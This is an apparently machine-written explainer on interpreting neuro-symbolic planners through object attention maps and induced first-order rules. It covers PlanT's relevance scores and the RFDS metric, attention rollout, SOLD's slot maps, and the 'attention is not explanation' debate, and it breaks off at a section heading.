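# Interpreting neuro-symbolic planners through object attention and induced first-order rules

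## Planners, objects, attention and logical rules

A neuro-symbolic planner is a system that chooses actions, or sequences of actions, using both neural networks and explicit symbols for objects, relations or rules. The networks handle things that are hard to write down, such as the contents of a camera image or the fine movements of a robot arm. The symbols represent facts that people can state, such as that one block is on another or that a car is crossing the road. Research on such combinations goes back at least to the 1990s and has grown quickly since the mid-2010s, when researchers found ways to train networks and logical rules together.

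Neuro-symbolic planners contain named objects and relations, so their designers often offer parts of them as explanations. Two kinds are common. An attention map shows which objects get the most weight while the network computes an action. A set of first-order rules, induced from the network's weights or its recorded behaviour, describes in general terms the situations that lead to each action. Either may describe the computation that produced a decision, only predict the decision, or merely look reasonable to a person. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how the planner, the attention and the rules work.

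### Three planner designs

The simplest design is a learned policy over objects, a function that maps the current scene to an action. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) built a driving planner, *PlanT*, this way. Its input is a list of nearby vehicles and segments of the route ahead, which a transformer, a neural network built around attention, turns into four future positions for the car. They trained it by imitation, adjusting the network to match the recorded driving of a rule-based expert in the CARLA simulator. When driving, PlanT produces a trajectory in one pass through the network, without comparing alternative plans.

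A planner can instead use a world model, a component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and search through predicted futures for actions that reach the goal. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a planner for small grid games. A neural encoder turns the first image into degrees of truth for statements such as "the agent is in cell (1,2)". Transition rules then predict each later state. For example, if the agent moves right from that cell and no wall is in the way, it will next be in cell (1,3). The planner adjusts a tentative action sequence by gradient ascent to maximize the goal's degree of truth. People wrote the transition rules, so only the encoder is trained. In LeWorldModel, the purely neural system used for comparison, both the encoder and the transition model are trained.

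Classical planners also search, but over operators, which are rules stating when an action is possible and what it changes. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025) describes a system that learns these operators from demonstrations with a simulated robot arm. An off-the-shelf planning program arranges the operators into a plan, and a separate neural network carries out each step.

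What an explanation has to cover depends on the planner's design. PlanT contains no logical rules, so any rule about it describes it from outside. The robot-arm system does use its operators in the search, but they only partly explain which plan it chooses. The planning program generates several plans, and the system picks the one most similar to the plans in the demonstrations, a preference that isn't written in the operators.

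### A junction and a tower

An object-centric state describes a scene as a set of objects, each with a feature vector, instead of a grid of pixels. For example, a car approaching a junction might have four vehicles around it. Vehicle v1 is straight ahead in the same lane, driving out of the junction. Vehicle v2 is coming from the right and will cross the car's path. Vehicle v3 is waiting in the oncoming lane, and v4 is following behind the car. PlanT represents each vehicle as six numbers: its speed, two coordinates relative to the car, orientation, width and length. For v2, these might be 8 m/s, 15 m ahead, 12 m to the right, 90 degrees, 2 m and 4.5 m. A later version, *PlanT 2.0* (2025), also represents pedestrians, static objects, emergency vehicles, stop signs and traffic lights.

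The tower has four blocks on a floor, with b1 on b2, b2 on b3 and b3 on b4. Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a world of this size and described it with a handful of predicates. A predicate is a property or relation, such as Top or On. An atom applies a predicate to terms, which are either names of particular objects or variables. The tower comes to six atoms:

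On(b1, b2), On(b2, b3), On(b3, b4), On(b4, floor), Top(b1), IsFloor(floor)

An atom without variables is a ground atom, or fact. The action is Move(X, Y), which puts X on Y, and only the topmost block of a column can move. Four blocks and a floor give 25 ground Move atoms, but only Move(b1, floor) has any effect in this state.

Logic programs usually adopt the closed-world assumption that any fact neither listed nor derivable is false, so On(b4, b1) is false here. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a missing fact as unknown, which suits a robot that cannot see everything around it.

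Some part of the system has to convert vectors into atoms. A symbol's grounding is its link to the features of the scene that activate it. For example, *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (Shindo, Dhami and Kersting, 2021) uses a small function of the distance between two objects' centres to compute the probability of the atom for their being close together. Grounding a variable, by contrast, means replacing it with a particular object, as when X becomes b1 and Top(X) becomes Top(b1).

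### Clauses and forward chaining

A clause, or rule, has a head and a body. The head atom holds whenever all the body atoms hold, and the variables stand for any object. Two clauses are enough to define "above":

Above(X, Y) ← On(X, Y)

Above(X, Z) ← On(X, Y), Above(Y, Z)

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". The logic is first-order because its variables range over objects, which also lets the same two clauses cover a tower of four blocks or four hundred.

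Forward chaining derives what follows from a set of facts. In each pass, it finds every grounding of a clause's variables that turns the whole body into known facts, then adds the resulting heads to the facts. On the tower, the first pass derives Above(b1, b2), Above(b2, b3), Above(b3, b4) and Above(b4, floor). The second pass uses those to derive Above(b1, b3), Above(b2, b4) and Above(b3, floor). The third adds Above(b1, b4) and Above(b2, floor), and the fourth adds Above(b1, floor). The fifth finds nothing new, so the process stops with ten derived facts. A person can retrace how each one was derived. Shindo and colleagues, among others, use a version in which facts carry probabilities and clauses carry weights, so that gradient descent can train the whole chain.

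### What one attention weight does

Attention is the operation by which a transformer lets the elements of its input affect one another. The standard formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A vector represents each element, here a vehicle, and three learned matrices turn that vector into a query, a key and a value. The queries, keys and values form the rows of Q, K and V, and d is the length of a query or key. QKᵀ contains a score for each pair of elements, which is high when the query of one points in the same direction as the key of the other. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its total, so each row contains positive numbers that add up to 1. The number in row i and column j is the attention weight of element i on element j. The output for element i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied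 by its weight in row i.

Suppose that, at the junction, the element from which the network reads its plan has scaled scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 with v1, v2, v3 and v4. This example omits the scores for the route segments and the element itself, which would be handled the same way. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. An attention map would show v1, the car ahead, as by far the brightest object.

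Those weights are mixing proportions. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, a study of PlanT 2.0, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) distinguish what a weight measures, which is how strongly information from an object enters another element's representation, from the object's causal effect on the output. The two can differ because, in the formula, an object's contribution also depends on the length of its value vector. If the value vector of v1 has length 0.1 and that of v2 has length 2, then v1 contributes a vector of length 0.06 and v2 one of length 0.45, about seven times as much, despite its smaller weight. Later layers may then amplify or discard either contribution. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and every head has its own table of weights, so a single map for the whole network depends on how the 64 tables are combined. Some other designs replace the graded weights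 with discrete choices, which amount to relations between objects.

### Inducing rules from examples

While forward chaining derives facts from rules, rule induction finds general rules that account for examples. Its classical form is inductive logic programming. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define the task as finding a hypothesis H, which is a set of clauses, given background knowledge B, positive examples E+ and negative examples E−. Together, B and H must entail all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. With noisy data, the goal is to entail as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

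Their opening example is about who is happy. Alice is happy, builds lego for a living and enjoys it. Bob builds lego without enjoying it, Claire enjoys it but is an estate agent, and Dave is an estate agent who does not enjoy it. None of those three is happy. The clause "A is happy if A is a lego builder" wrongly entails that Bob is happy, and "A is happy if A enjoys lego" wrongly entails that Claire is. A clause with both conditions in its body entails that Alice is happy and does not entail this for anyone else.

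A planner's recorded choices can serve as examples in the same way. Suppose a planner unstacks the tower by moving b1, then b2, then b3 to the floor. The atoms of each state are background knowledge, the moves it made are positive examples and the moves it did not make are negative ones. At least two clauses fit this record without error:

Move(X, floor) ← Top(X), On(X, Y), On(Y, Z)

Move(X, floor) ← Top(X), Above(X, b4)

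Under the clause with two On atoms, any topmost block that rests on another block goes to the floor. (If Y is itself on something, Y cannot be the floor.) Under the clause that mentions b4, only blocks stacked above b4 do. If the blocks are in two columns, with b1 on b2 and b3 on b4, the On clause allows moving b1 or b3, whereas the b4 clause allows only b3. The record does not favour either clause, but a common tie-breaker favours the b4 clause because it is shorter. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025), for example, ranks hypotheses by the number of misclassified examples and then by the number of atoms they contain. A designer can exclude the b4 clause by forbidding names of particular blocks, but that restricts the hypotheses before there is any evidence about the planner. More varied states also help to separate the two clauses. The experiments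 in *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) train an unstacking agent on a single column and then test it with, among other things, the blocks in two columns.

Operators learned from demonstrations can also include coincidences as preconditions. Keller and colleagues group the observed transitions by their effects and keep as preconditions whatever was true in every transition in a group. If a spare block sat untouched on the floor in every demonstration, its presence there would become a precondition of the action.

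### Policy rules and operators

The clauses for unstacking are policy rules, which map a situation to the action the planner takes. An operator describes when an action is possible and what it changes. The operator for moving X from block Y to the floor requires that X is on top of its column and rests on Y. After the move, On(X, floor) and Top(Y) are true and On(X, Y) is false. The operator's conditions are nearly the same as the policy rule's, but they determine only which moves are possible. In the state with two columns, the operators for moving blocks permit four moves: b1 or b3 to the floor, b1 onto b3, and b3 onto b1. A planner that is clearing the columns and one that is building a single tower can share every operator and still make different moves. The policy rule for unstacking doesn't specify that Top(Y) becomes true after the move, so it can't be used to predict the next state.

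Chen and colleagues provide both kinds of rule for a domain in which a robot carries items between locations. Their pick operator requires the robot and the item to be at the same location and the gripper to be free. Its effects are that the robot holds the item, the item is no longer at the location, and the gripper is no longer free. Unlike this operator, one of their policy rules refers to the goal. Under that rule, the robot places an item at its current location if it is holding the item and the goal is for the item to be there.

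Their system, BISON, needs demonstrations to derive policy rules from operators. It uses a procedure called goal regression, working backwards from the goal through a demonstrated sequence of actions. At each action, it removes from the goal whatever the action makes true and adds the action's preconditions. For the goal "item at this location" and the final action "place", the result is "the robot holds the item and is at this location", which is the condition of the policy rule above. Replacing the particular objects with variables makes the rule general.

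BISON's policy rules also run faster than planning with operators, because they involve no search. With low-level robot control left out, they solved problems with 10,000 blocks in a few seconds. LAMA, an established planner that searches over operators, struggled with a few hundred objects under a 100-second limit. A policy rule that the system executes also directly explains the choice of high-level action. With operators, the explanation must also include the goal, the search procedure and whatever decides between plans that work equally well.

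### Plausibility, fidelity and faithfulness

Plausibility is how far a readout agrees with what a person thinks should matter. At the junction, a map that highlights v2, the crossing vehicle, is plausible to drivers. Fidelity is how often a readout predicts the same output as the model on a given set of inputs. Policy rules yield actions, so their fidelity is simple to measure by comparing those actions with the planner's. An attention map yields no action by itself, so a fidelity test needs an extra step, such as asking people to guess the model's decision from the input and the map. Faithfulness is how far a readout matches what actually determines the model's output, including on inputs not yet seen. Rules extracted from a network can also be judged by two logical standards, soundness (they derive nothing that the model does not predict) and completeness (they derive everything it predicts).

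Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate plausibility and faithfulness, and that doing so is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need one. They also hold that a claim that a model is inherently interpretable must be verified. This matters for neuro-symbolic planners, because readable symbols are much of their appeal. Since any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary between tasks and kinds of input.

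A readout can be plausible and have high fidelity but still be unfaithful. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings showing both the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on, whatever is in the road. Suppose the recorded driver brakes only for pedestrians, and someone uses the network's outputs on those recordings to induce the rule "brake if a pedestrian is ahead". The rule is plausible, and it matches the network on nearly every recorded frame because pedestrians, the light and braking occur together. But if someone covers the light while a pedestrian is ahead, the rule predicts braking and the network drives on. The network would also fail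 to brake on a real road with the light uncovered, because the light comes on only once the network brakes.

De Haan and colleagues also measured the effect described in the brake-light thought experiment. They printed the previous action as a small number on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the network given the number matched held-out expert play better than a network without it, but scored worse when it played the game. They also reproduce driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained one network with a record of the car's past positions and one without. The network with the record fitted held-out demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). On the road, it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, though the spread was wide in both cases.

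PlanT, BISON's low-level controller and the neural skills in Keller and colleagues' system all learn by imitation, so the problem is relevant to neuro-symbolic planners. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases in robotics, including general-purpose policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Most known cases have needed their own remedy. The general remedy is to ask the expert for the right action while the learner is running, which takes a lot of the expert's time.

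## Attention weights as scores of object relevance

Researchers score object relevance by choosing which attention weights to read and then usually combining them across many layers and heads into one number per object. Early maps showed the weights of single heads.

### Keys and locks in Box-World

Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew maps of this kind for an agent playing Box-World, a puzzle they designed. Each level is a 12-by-12-pixel room with scattered coloured keys and locked boxes. A key opens a lock of its own colour and works only once. Most boxes contain another key, and one contains a gem, which is the goal. Opening a wrong box puts the gem out of reach.

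A few convolutional layers in the agent's network compute features from small patches of the image. They produce a grid of vectors, and each grid cell counts as an entity, since the network receives no list of objects. Self-attention then lets all the cells exchange information, several times in some versions. Agents with attention solved more than 98% of levels, while agents with extra convolutional layers instead solved fewer than 75%.

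For the maps, Zambaldi and colleagues examined the attention weights from cells containing keys. In one head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open. In another, it attended mostly to the agent's position, perhaps as an aid to navigation. Matching colours could have produced the key-lock pattern, so they repeated the analysis with an input code that paired keys and locks arbitrarily. Keys and their locks still attended to each other. They concluded that the agent's internal computations were interpretable and fitted the task.

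The agent also solved 97% of levels that required a key-lock pair it had never needed in training, while the agent without attention solved 13%. So the agent with attention had probably learned something general about unlocking. But Zambaldi and colleagues never altered a weight to see if the agent's moves changed, so it is unclear whether the agent relied on the weights in the map to solve these levels. The maps also show relations between cells, and have no row of weights for the move. After the attention steps, the network takes the largest value of each feature across the grid and computes the move from those values.

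Even the position of a high attention weight can mislead. In one Box-World map in *Relational-Grid-World* (2020), the agent gives weight to empty cells around the key and around itself. *Relational-Grid-World* attributes this to each convolution covering more than one cell, so that the vector for an empty cell already contains information about its neighbours.

### PlanT's relevance score

PlanT, the driving planner from the junction example, avoids both difficulties at its input. In the main experiments, the simulator supplies the vehicles within 30 metres, and each becomes one token, a vector that enters the transformer. Two more tokens represent the route ahead, each for a rectangular segment up to 10 metres long. Six numbers describe each vehicle or segment, but for a segment, its place in the order of segments replaces the speed. To form the token, the network multiplies these numbers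 by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector that marks the token as a vehicle or a route segment.

A further token, the CLS token, collects information for the plan. After the last transformer layer, a small recurrent network converts its vector into the four planned positions, called waypoints, and standard controllers turn these into steering, throttle and braking. The CLS token enters the transformer with the same values in every scene, so a vehicle can influence the waypoints only through attention, which makes attention a good place to look for explanations.

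However, according to Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Material for PlanT*, a flag for the state of the next traffic light and a target point on the route enter the computation after the transformer. A red light therefore never gets an attention weight. If PlanT stops at a light in traffic, some vehicle will still rank highest, and a viewer could easily mistake that vehicle for the reason PlanT stopped.

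The relevance score of a vehicle v is the sum of the CLS token's attention weights on it over all layers and heads:

r(v) = Σ over layers l, Σ over heads h, of A(l, h)[CLS, v]

Here A(l, h) is the table of attention weights for head h in layer l. The largest version of PlanT has 64 of these weights per vehicle. A single forward pass produces them all, so reading them out takes almost no extra computation.

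Renz and colleagues show several scenes in which the top-ranked vehicle is the one a driver would watch. When PlanT merges into a lane, it scores moving vehicles approaching from the rear highest. In another scene, two nearby vehicles are pulling away at high speed, and the top score goes to a more distant vehicle behind them, which PlanT's car would hit if it did not brake.

Sometimes, however, the highest score goes to a vehicle very close behind the car, while the vehicle that matters is elsewhere. The scores alone don't reveal whether the planner or the explanation is at fault. PlanT might be reacting to the vehicle behind. Information about the rear is useful to it in general, since adding vehicles behind the car to the input raised its driving score from 72.86 to 81.36. Or PlanT might be responding to the right vehicle while the sum of weights points to the wrong one.

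### The Relative Filtered Driving Score

Renz and colleagues devised the Relative Filtered Driving Score (RFDS) to add a numerical measure to their visualizations. It uses the rule-based expert that PlanT learned to imitate. The expert forecasts every vehicle's path, checks for collisions with its own, and brakes if it finds one. At any moment when it is braking, a single vehicle is the cause.

To compute the RFDS, the learned planner runs once without controlling the car and ranks the vehicles. The expert then drives, with only the top-ranked vehicle included in its input. If the ranking omits the vehicle it needs to brake for, it may crash. The result is relative to the expert's normal performance:

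RFDS = 100 × (driving score with only the top-ranked vehicle) / (driving score with all vehicles)

The driving score is the share of each route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every infraction and averaged over routes. For example, a collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6.

Renz and colleagues compared PlanT with a simple distance ranking and with PlanCNN, a convolutional planner that receives the same vehicles and route drawn as an image. Because PlanCNN has no attention weights, they erased one vehicle at a time from its input and ranked the vehicles by how far the predicted waypoints moved.

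| Planner | How vehicles are ranked | RFDS |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearest to the car first | 29.13 ± 0.54 |
| PlanCNN | Change in waypoints when the vehicle is erased | 82.83 ± 6.79 |
| PlanT | Sum of attention weights from the CLS token | 96.82 ± 2.12 |

With all vehicles in its input, the expert has a driving score of about 77 on Longest6, a benchmark of 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. An RFDS of 96.82 would correspond to a driving score of about 74, and 29.13 to about 22. The low result for the nearest vehicle shows that the task is not trivial. PlanT's ranking contains a lot of information about which vehicle the expert needs to know about.

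### What the RFDS measures

PlanT and PlanCNN differ in both the planner and the readout, so PlanT's lead does not show that attention is a better readout than erasing vehicles. PlanCNN's waypoints may depend on the wrong vehicles, in which case erasing vehicles would correctly reveal that dependence but receive a lower score. The published comparison does not test PlanT by erasing its vehicles, which would have separated the two effects and only requires deleting tokens.

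Erasing vehicles can understate their relevance. If two stopped vehicles block the lane, removing either one leaves a reason to brake, so the waypoints may hardly move and neither vehicle will rank high. This could explain some of PlanCNN's errors, which Renz and colleagues found were more prominent in crowded scenes. Still, unlike a sum of attention weights, the method measures a change in the planner's own output.

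The RFDS also takes the expert's reasons as the standard, so it measures plausibility as judged by a computer program instead of a person. PlanT and the expert sometimes drive differently. The expert tends to enter a junction, foresee a collision and stop in the middle, where it blocks traffic or gets hit, while PlanT more often waits outside. A faithful explanation of why PlanT is waiting might name a vehicle that the expert has no reason to brake for yet, and naming it does not raise the RFDS. A poor ranking does not lower the RFDS on a clear road, where the expert can ignore every vehicle without crashing.

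Most importantly for faithfulness, the score doesn't depend on PlanT's waypoints. If the trained recurrent network that produces the waypoints were replaced with one that had random weights, PlanT could no longer drive, but the transformer's attention weights, the ranking and the RFDS would stay the same. Renz and colleagues present this independence from driving ability as a strength, because it allows a fair comparison between planners. But it also means that PlanT could score 96.82 even if its waypoints didn't depend on the top-ranked vehicle at all. PlanT's good driving suggests that its waypoints do respond to other vehicles, but it doesn't show which vehicle they respond to in a given scene.

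The PlanT code released by the research group autonomousvision has an option that comes closer to testing this. It removes all vehicles except those with the highest attention scores and lets PlanT drive, whereas the published RFDS figures use only the expert. If PlanT drove just as well when given only the vehicle it ranked highest, that vehicle would be enough for good driving. PlanT's plan might still have changed, though, since quite different trajectories can earn the same driving score.

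*Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) defines scores that compare the trajectories directly, for planners that work from camera images. Let ŷ be the planned trajectory for the full image and ŷ(S) the trajectory when only a set of image regions S is left visible. The sufficiency score is

F(S) = −‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖

The first score reaches its maximum of zero when the visible regions alone reproduce the original plan. A second score, for necessity, rises as the plan moves further from the original when those regions are hidden and everything else remains. One can compute both scores for PlanT by keeping or deleting vehicles, without consulting an expert. *PlanT 2.0* applies the same general idea by moving, adding and removing objects and observing how the plan changes.

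### SOLD and its attention over past objects

PlanT starts from a list of objects, but a robot with a camera has to find them first. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz et al., 2025) presents a system that learns to do this without labels and then learns to control a simulated robot arm. It divides each video frame among two to ten slots, which are vectors of 128 numbers that each come to represent one object or part of one. A form of attention fills the slots, using a softmax over the slots at each image location, so giving one slot more weight there leaves less for the others. A decoder turns each slot back into a picture of its object and a mask showing which pixels it covers. The system is trained to make these pictures, when combined, reproduce the frame.

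A world model then predicts the next slots from the past slots and actions. From a single frame, it can predict the next 50. SOLD uses it to train an actor, the network that chooses actions. From a real starting point, the actor picks an action, the world model predicts the resulting slots and reward, and the process repeats for 15 steps. Training on many of these imagined rollouts shifts the actor towards actions with higher predicted returns. When it controls the arm, the actor computes each action directly from the history of slots, without searching through imagined futures. An attention map of the actor can therefore explain the action it produces, but it contains no comparison of alternative plans.

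The slots clearly help. In tasks where the arm must find the object whose colour differs from the rest and reach, push or lift it, SOLD succeeded in 74.6% of trials on average. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two strong systems without object slots, succeeded in 33.1% and 17.3%. A version of SOLD with an ordinary image encoder succeeded in only 6.9%, despite having about five times as many parameters.

To make the maps, Mosbach and colleagues traced attention from the actor's output token back to the slots in the current and earlier frames, and coloured each object's mask by the result. In their main example, the arm pushes a green cube to a place marked by a red sphere. The map highlights the robot and the cube and leaves the distractor blocks dark. By the end, the sphere has been hidden for 15 steps, yet the map highlights it in the last frame where it was visible. In a second example, a lifting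 task, most of the attention is on the gripper and the target block in the current frame, with some on earlier frames where the sphere was easier to see.

The highlighted sphere is the more informative detail because the actor's attention has a built-in penalty that grows with a slot's age, so the trained network must have scored that old slot high enough to overcome it. A lay summary of *SOLD* on the website of the conference that published it goes further, saying that people can see which objects agents are "paying attention to in order to select their action". This causal claim rests on visual evidence. Mosbach and colleagues did not count how often the maps pick out the right objects, and they did not change a highlighted slot to see what the arm would do, for example by moving the sphere in the old slot and checking whether the arm pushed the cube to the new place. Both of their examples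 also come from tasks with a fixed target colour. They published no map for the odd-one-out tasks, which require comparing objects and where SOLD has its largest advantage.

### Adding up weights after tokens have mixed

PlanT's sum is one of several ways to combine layers. *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which inspired SOLD's tasks, maps a block-stacking robot's attention using only the final layer. The block about to be placed gets the most attention, and blocks already in the tower get less the closer they are to the bottom. SOLD's maps use attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). These methods can give different relevance scores because the tokens change from layer to layer.

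The token for vehicle v1 enters the first layer containing only v1's attributes, and attention then adds information from other tokens. In the second layer, a weight on "v1" therefore applies to this mixture, and after several layers the label reflects the token's origin more than its contents. PlanT's training particularly encourages this mixing because the model must also predict each vehicle's next position, speed and other attributes from that vehicle's token, and a vehicle's motion often depends on the traffic around it.

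This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the junction has only v1, the car ahead, and v2, the vehicle about to cross, and the transformer has two layers with one head each. In the first layer, the CLS token puts a weight of 0.8 on itself, 0.1 on v1 and 0.1 on v2. The v1 token puts 0.1 on itself and 0.9 on v2, and the v2 token puts all its weight on itself. In the second layer, the CLS token puts 0.2 on itself, 0.6 on v1 and 0.2 on v2. PlanT's readout adds the layers, which gives v1 a score of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and v2 a score of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the car ahead ranks first.

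Rollout instead follows the information back to the input. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the token's existing vector, so rollout assumes that half of each token stays as it was and half comes from attention:

Â = ½A + ½I

where A is a layer's table of weights, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix. The share of an input in a later token is then the product of the weights along each path between them, added up over all paths, as *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) illustrates with a two-layer example. Multiplying the matrices Â for all the layers does this in one operation.

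At the junction, the CLS token's second-layer weights become 0.6 on itself, 0.3 on v1 and 0.1 on v2. In the first layer, the CLS token takes 0.05 from each vehicle, and the v1 token is now 0.55 v1 and 0.45 v2. The shares are

v1: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.195

v2: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.265

The crossing vehicle, v2, now ranks first because much of the information the CLS token received from v1 had come from v2. In an RFDS test, using the sum would give the expert only v1, which is driving away, and omit v2.

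Abnar and Zuidema tested how well attention weights reflect each word's importance in a six-layer language model trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer. For 2,000 sentences, they compared the ranking of words by this effect with the ranking by attention weights from the CLS token. The average rank correlation was 0.69 for the weights in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 for those in the other five. Rollout through all six layers reached 0.71.

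Their result does not carry over directly to PlanT, which differs in size and inputs, but it does suggest that PlanT's score should not count every layer equally. How misleading the sum is depends on the weights in the later layers. In the language model, these were often almost uniform, and adding nearly the same amount to every object barely affects a ranking. The sum is more misleading when a later layer concentrates its weight on a token whose contents came from other tokens, as at the junction.

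Summing attention weights across heads can also mix different relations. In Box-World, one head related keys to locks and another related them to the agent, so the sum would describe neither relation. The weights also omit the length of the value vectors, which can differ between heads. If one head gives a very high weight to v4, the vehicle following the car, but has value vectors close to zero, v4 can rank first in the sum while contributing almost nothing. This could explain PlanT's occasional preference for a vehicle close behind.

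Rollout accounts for mixing between layers but, like raw attention weights, doesn't measure the size of a contribution. Rola (2026) points out in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* that rollout describes only how attention distributes weight between tokens, leaving out the value and output matrices, the normalization steps and the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer. Its advantage over the raw weights can also be slight. Abnar and Zuidema tested a sentiment classifier, measuring each word's importance by the gradient, the output's sensitivity to small changes in that word. In the last layer, the gradient's correlation was 0.13 with rollout and 0.09 with the raw weights.

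The fixed half-and-half assumption can hide which of two objects the actor is using, as a case from Rola shows. If two tokens attend only to each other, averaging with the identity matrix gives both the same row, half from one and half from the other. If this happened to the gripper and the cube in one of SOLD's layers, later attention to either token would count equally towards both objects, and the map would score them equally whichever one the actor was using.

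## Whether an attended object drives the decision

PlanT's sum, attention rollout and SOLD's maps all describe how a network distributes attention weight in a single run. They do not establish that an object caused a decision, for example that the car braked because of the crossing vehicle. People tend to draw such causal conclusions from them, but doing so requires several further assumptions.

### From a high weight to a cause

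Suppose the car at the junction brakes, and v2, the crossing vehicle, has the highest weight. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The token for v2 has the highest attention weight.
2. A token with a high weight contributes a lot to the vector from which the network computes the plan.
3. What the v2 token contributes is information about v2.
4. Without that contribution, the plan would have been different.
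5. Nothing outside the attention map accounts for the braking instead.
6. Therefore, the car braked because of v2.

The map establishes only premise 1. Small value vectors can make premise 2 false, as they did for v1 in the earlier example. Premise 3 can fail after the first layer, once tokens have mixed. Premise 5 is false when PlanT stops at a red light, because the flag for the light bypasses the transformer.

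Premise 4 can fail even in a network with a single attention layer, large value vectors and no other inputs. Let a be the attention weight on an object, u its value vector and o the attention output, which is the weighted sum of all the value vectors. Deleting the object leaves the other scores unchanged, so the softmax divides its weight among the remaining objects in proportion to their own weights. The output therefore changes by

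o′ − o = a / (1 − a) × (o − u)

Deleting an object has no effect on the output if its value vector equals the weighted average, however high its weight. At the junction, the weights on v1 to v4 were 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. Suppose each value vector is a single number, a braking signal, which is 0.58 for v1, 1 for v2 and 0 for the other two. The output is then 0.58. Deleting v1 raises the weight on v2 to 0.58, and the output stays the same. Deleting v2 instead lowers the output to 0.46, even though v1 has nearly three times the weight of v2.

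The token for v1 contributed 0.35 of the original sum of 0.58, but someone who asks whether the car braked because of v1 usually wants to know what would have happened without it.

### The dispute over attention in language models

Researchers on language models debated this inference before it became common for planners. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks on tasks such as judging film reviews, sorting news articles and finding diagnoses in hospital notes. Most of the networks used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. The network then used attention to average these vectors and made its prediction from the average.

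Their first experiment compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the prediction when they left the word out. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.3 with leaving words out. On newsgroup posts, both were below 0.15. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processed each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. They suspected that the LSTM caused the low correlations, because its vector for one word can contain information from all the others. Such mixing violates premise 3, and it can also happen in a transformer's later layers.

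In the second experiment, they changed only the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often barely moved the prediction, even where one word had most of the weight. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", yet the prediction was the same. The exception was hospital notes that the network classified as diabetic, where shuffling changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words nearly settle the diagnosis.

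Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first experiment but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network, which computes its weights from the text, would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may be an explanation without being the only one. Finding different weights that give the same prediction does not show that the original weights misdescribe the computation.

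However, this second objection implies the main point about premise 4. If the prediction would have been the same with the weight elsewhere, the high weight on "waste" was not necessary for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also forced attention to be uniform and found that this made almost no difference on the two news datasets. On one of them, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.960 instead of 0.964. On the diabetes dataset, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. Weights that a network does not need are poor evidence about its reasons, so they dropped the news datasets. They then managed to train networks to reach the same predictions with different attention weights, but these weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found.

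Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On diabetes, its F1 score was 0.404 with uniform weights, 0.503 with weights from the network trained to produce unusual weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But like the Relative Filtered Driving Score, in which PlanT's weights help a different driver, the experiment shows only that the weights are useful to another system. It does not show that the LSTM's own prediction depended on the words with high weights.

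*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes a test in which the relevant words are known, because the datasets were altered so that only certain words, and not similar ones, correlate with the label. The trained models were over 97% accurate. In one run, all the attention was on the relevant words, but this did not hold across ten more training runs, and some models gave irrelevant words more weight than chance. Equally accurate models can therefore have quite different attention maps.

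### Testing saliency maps in games

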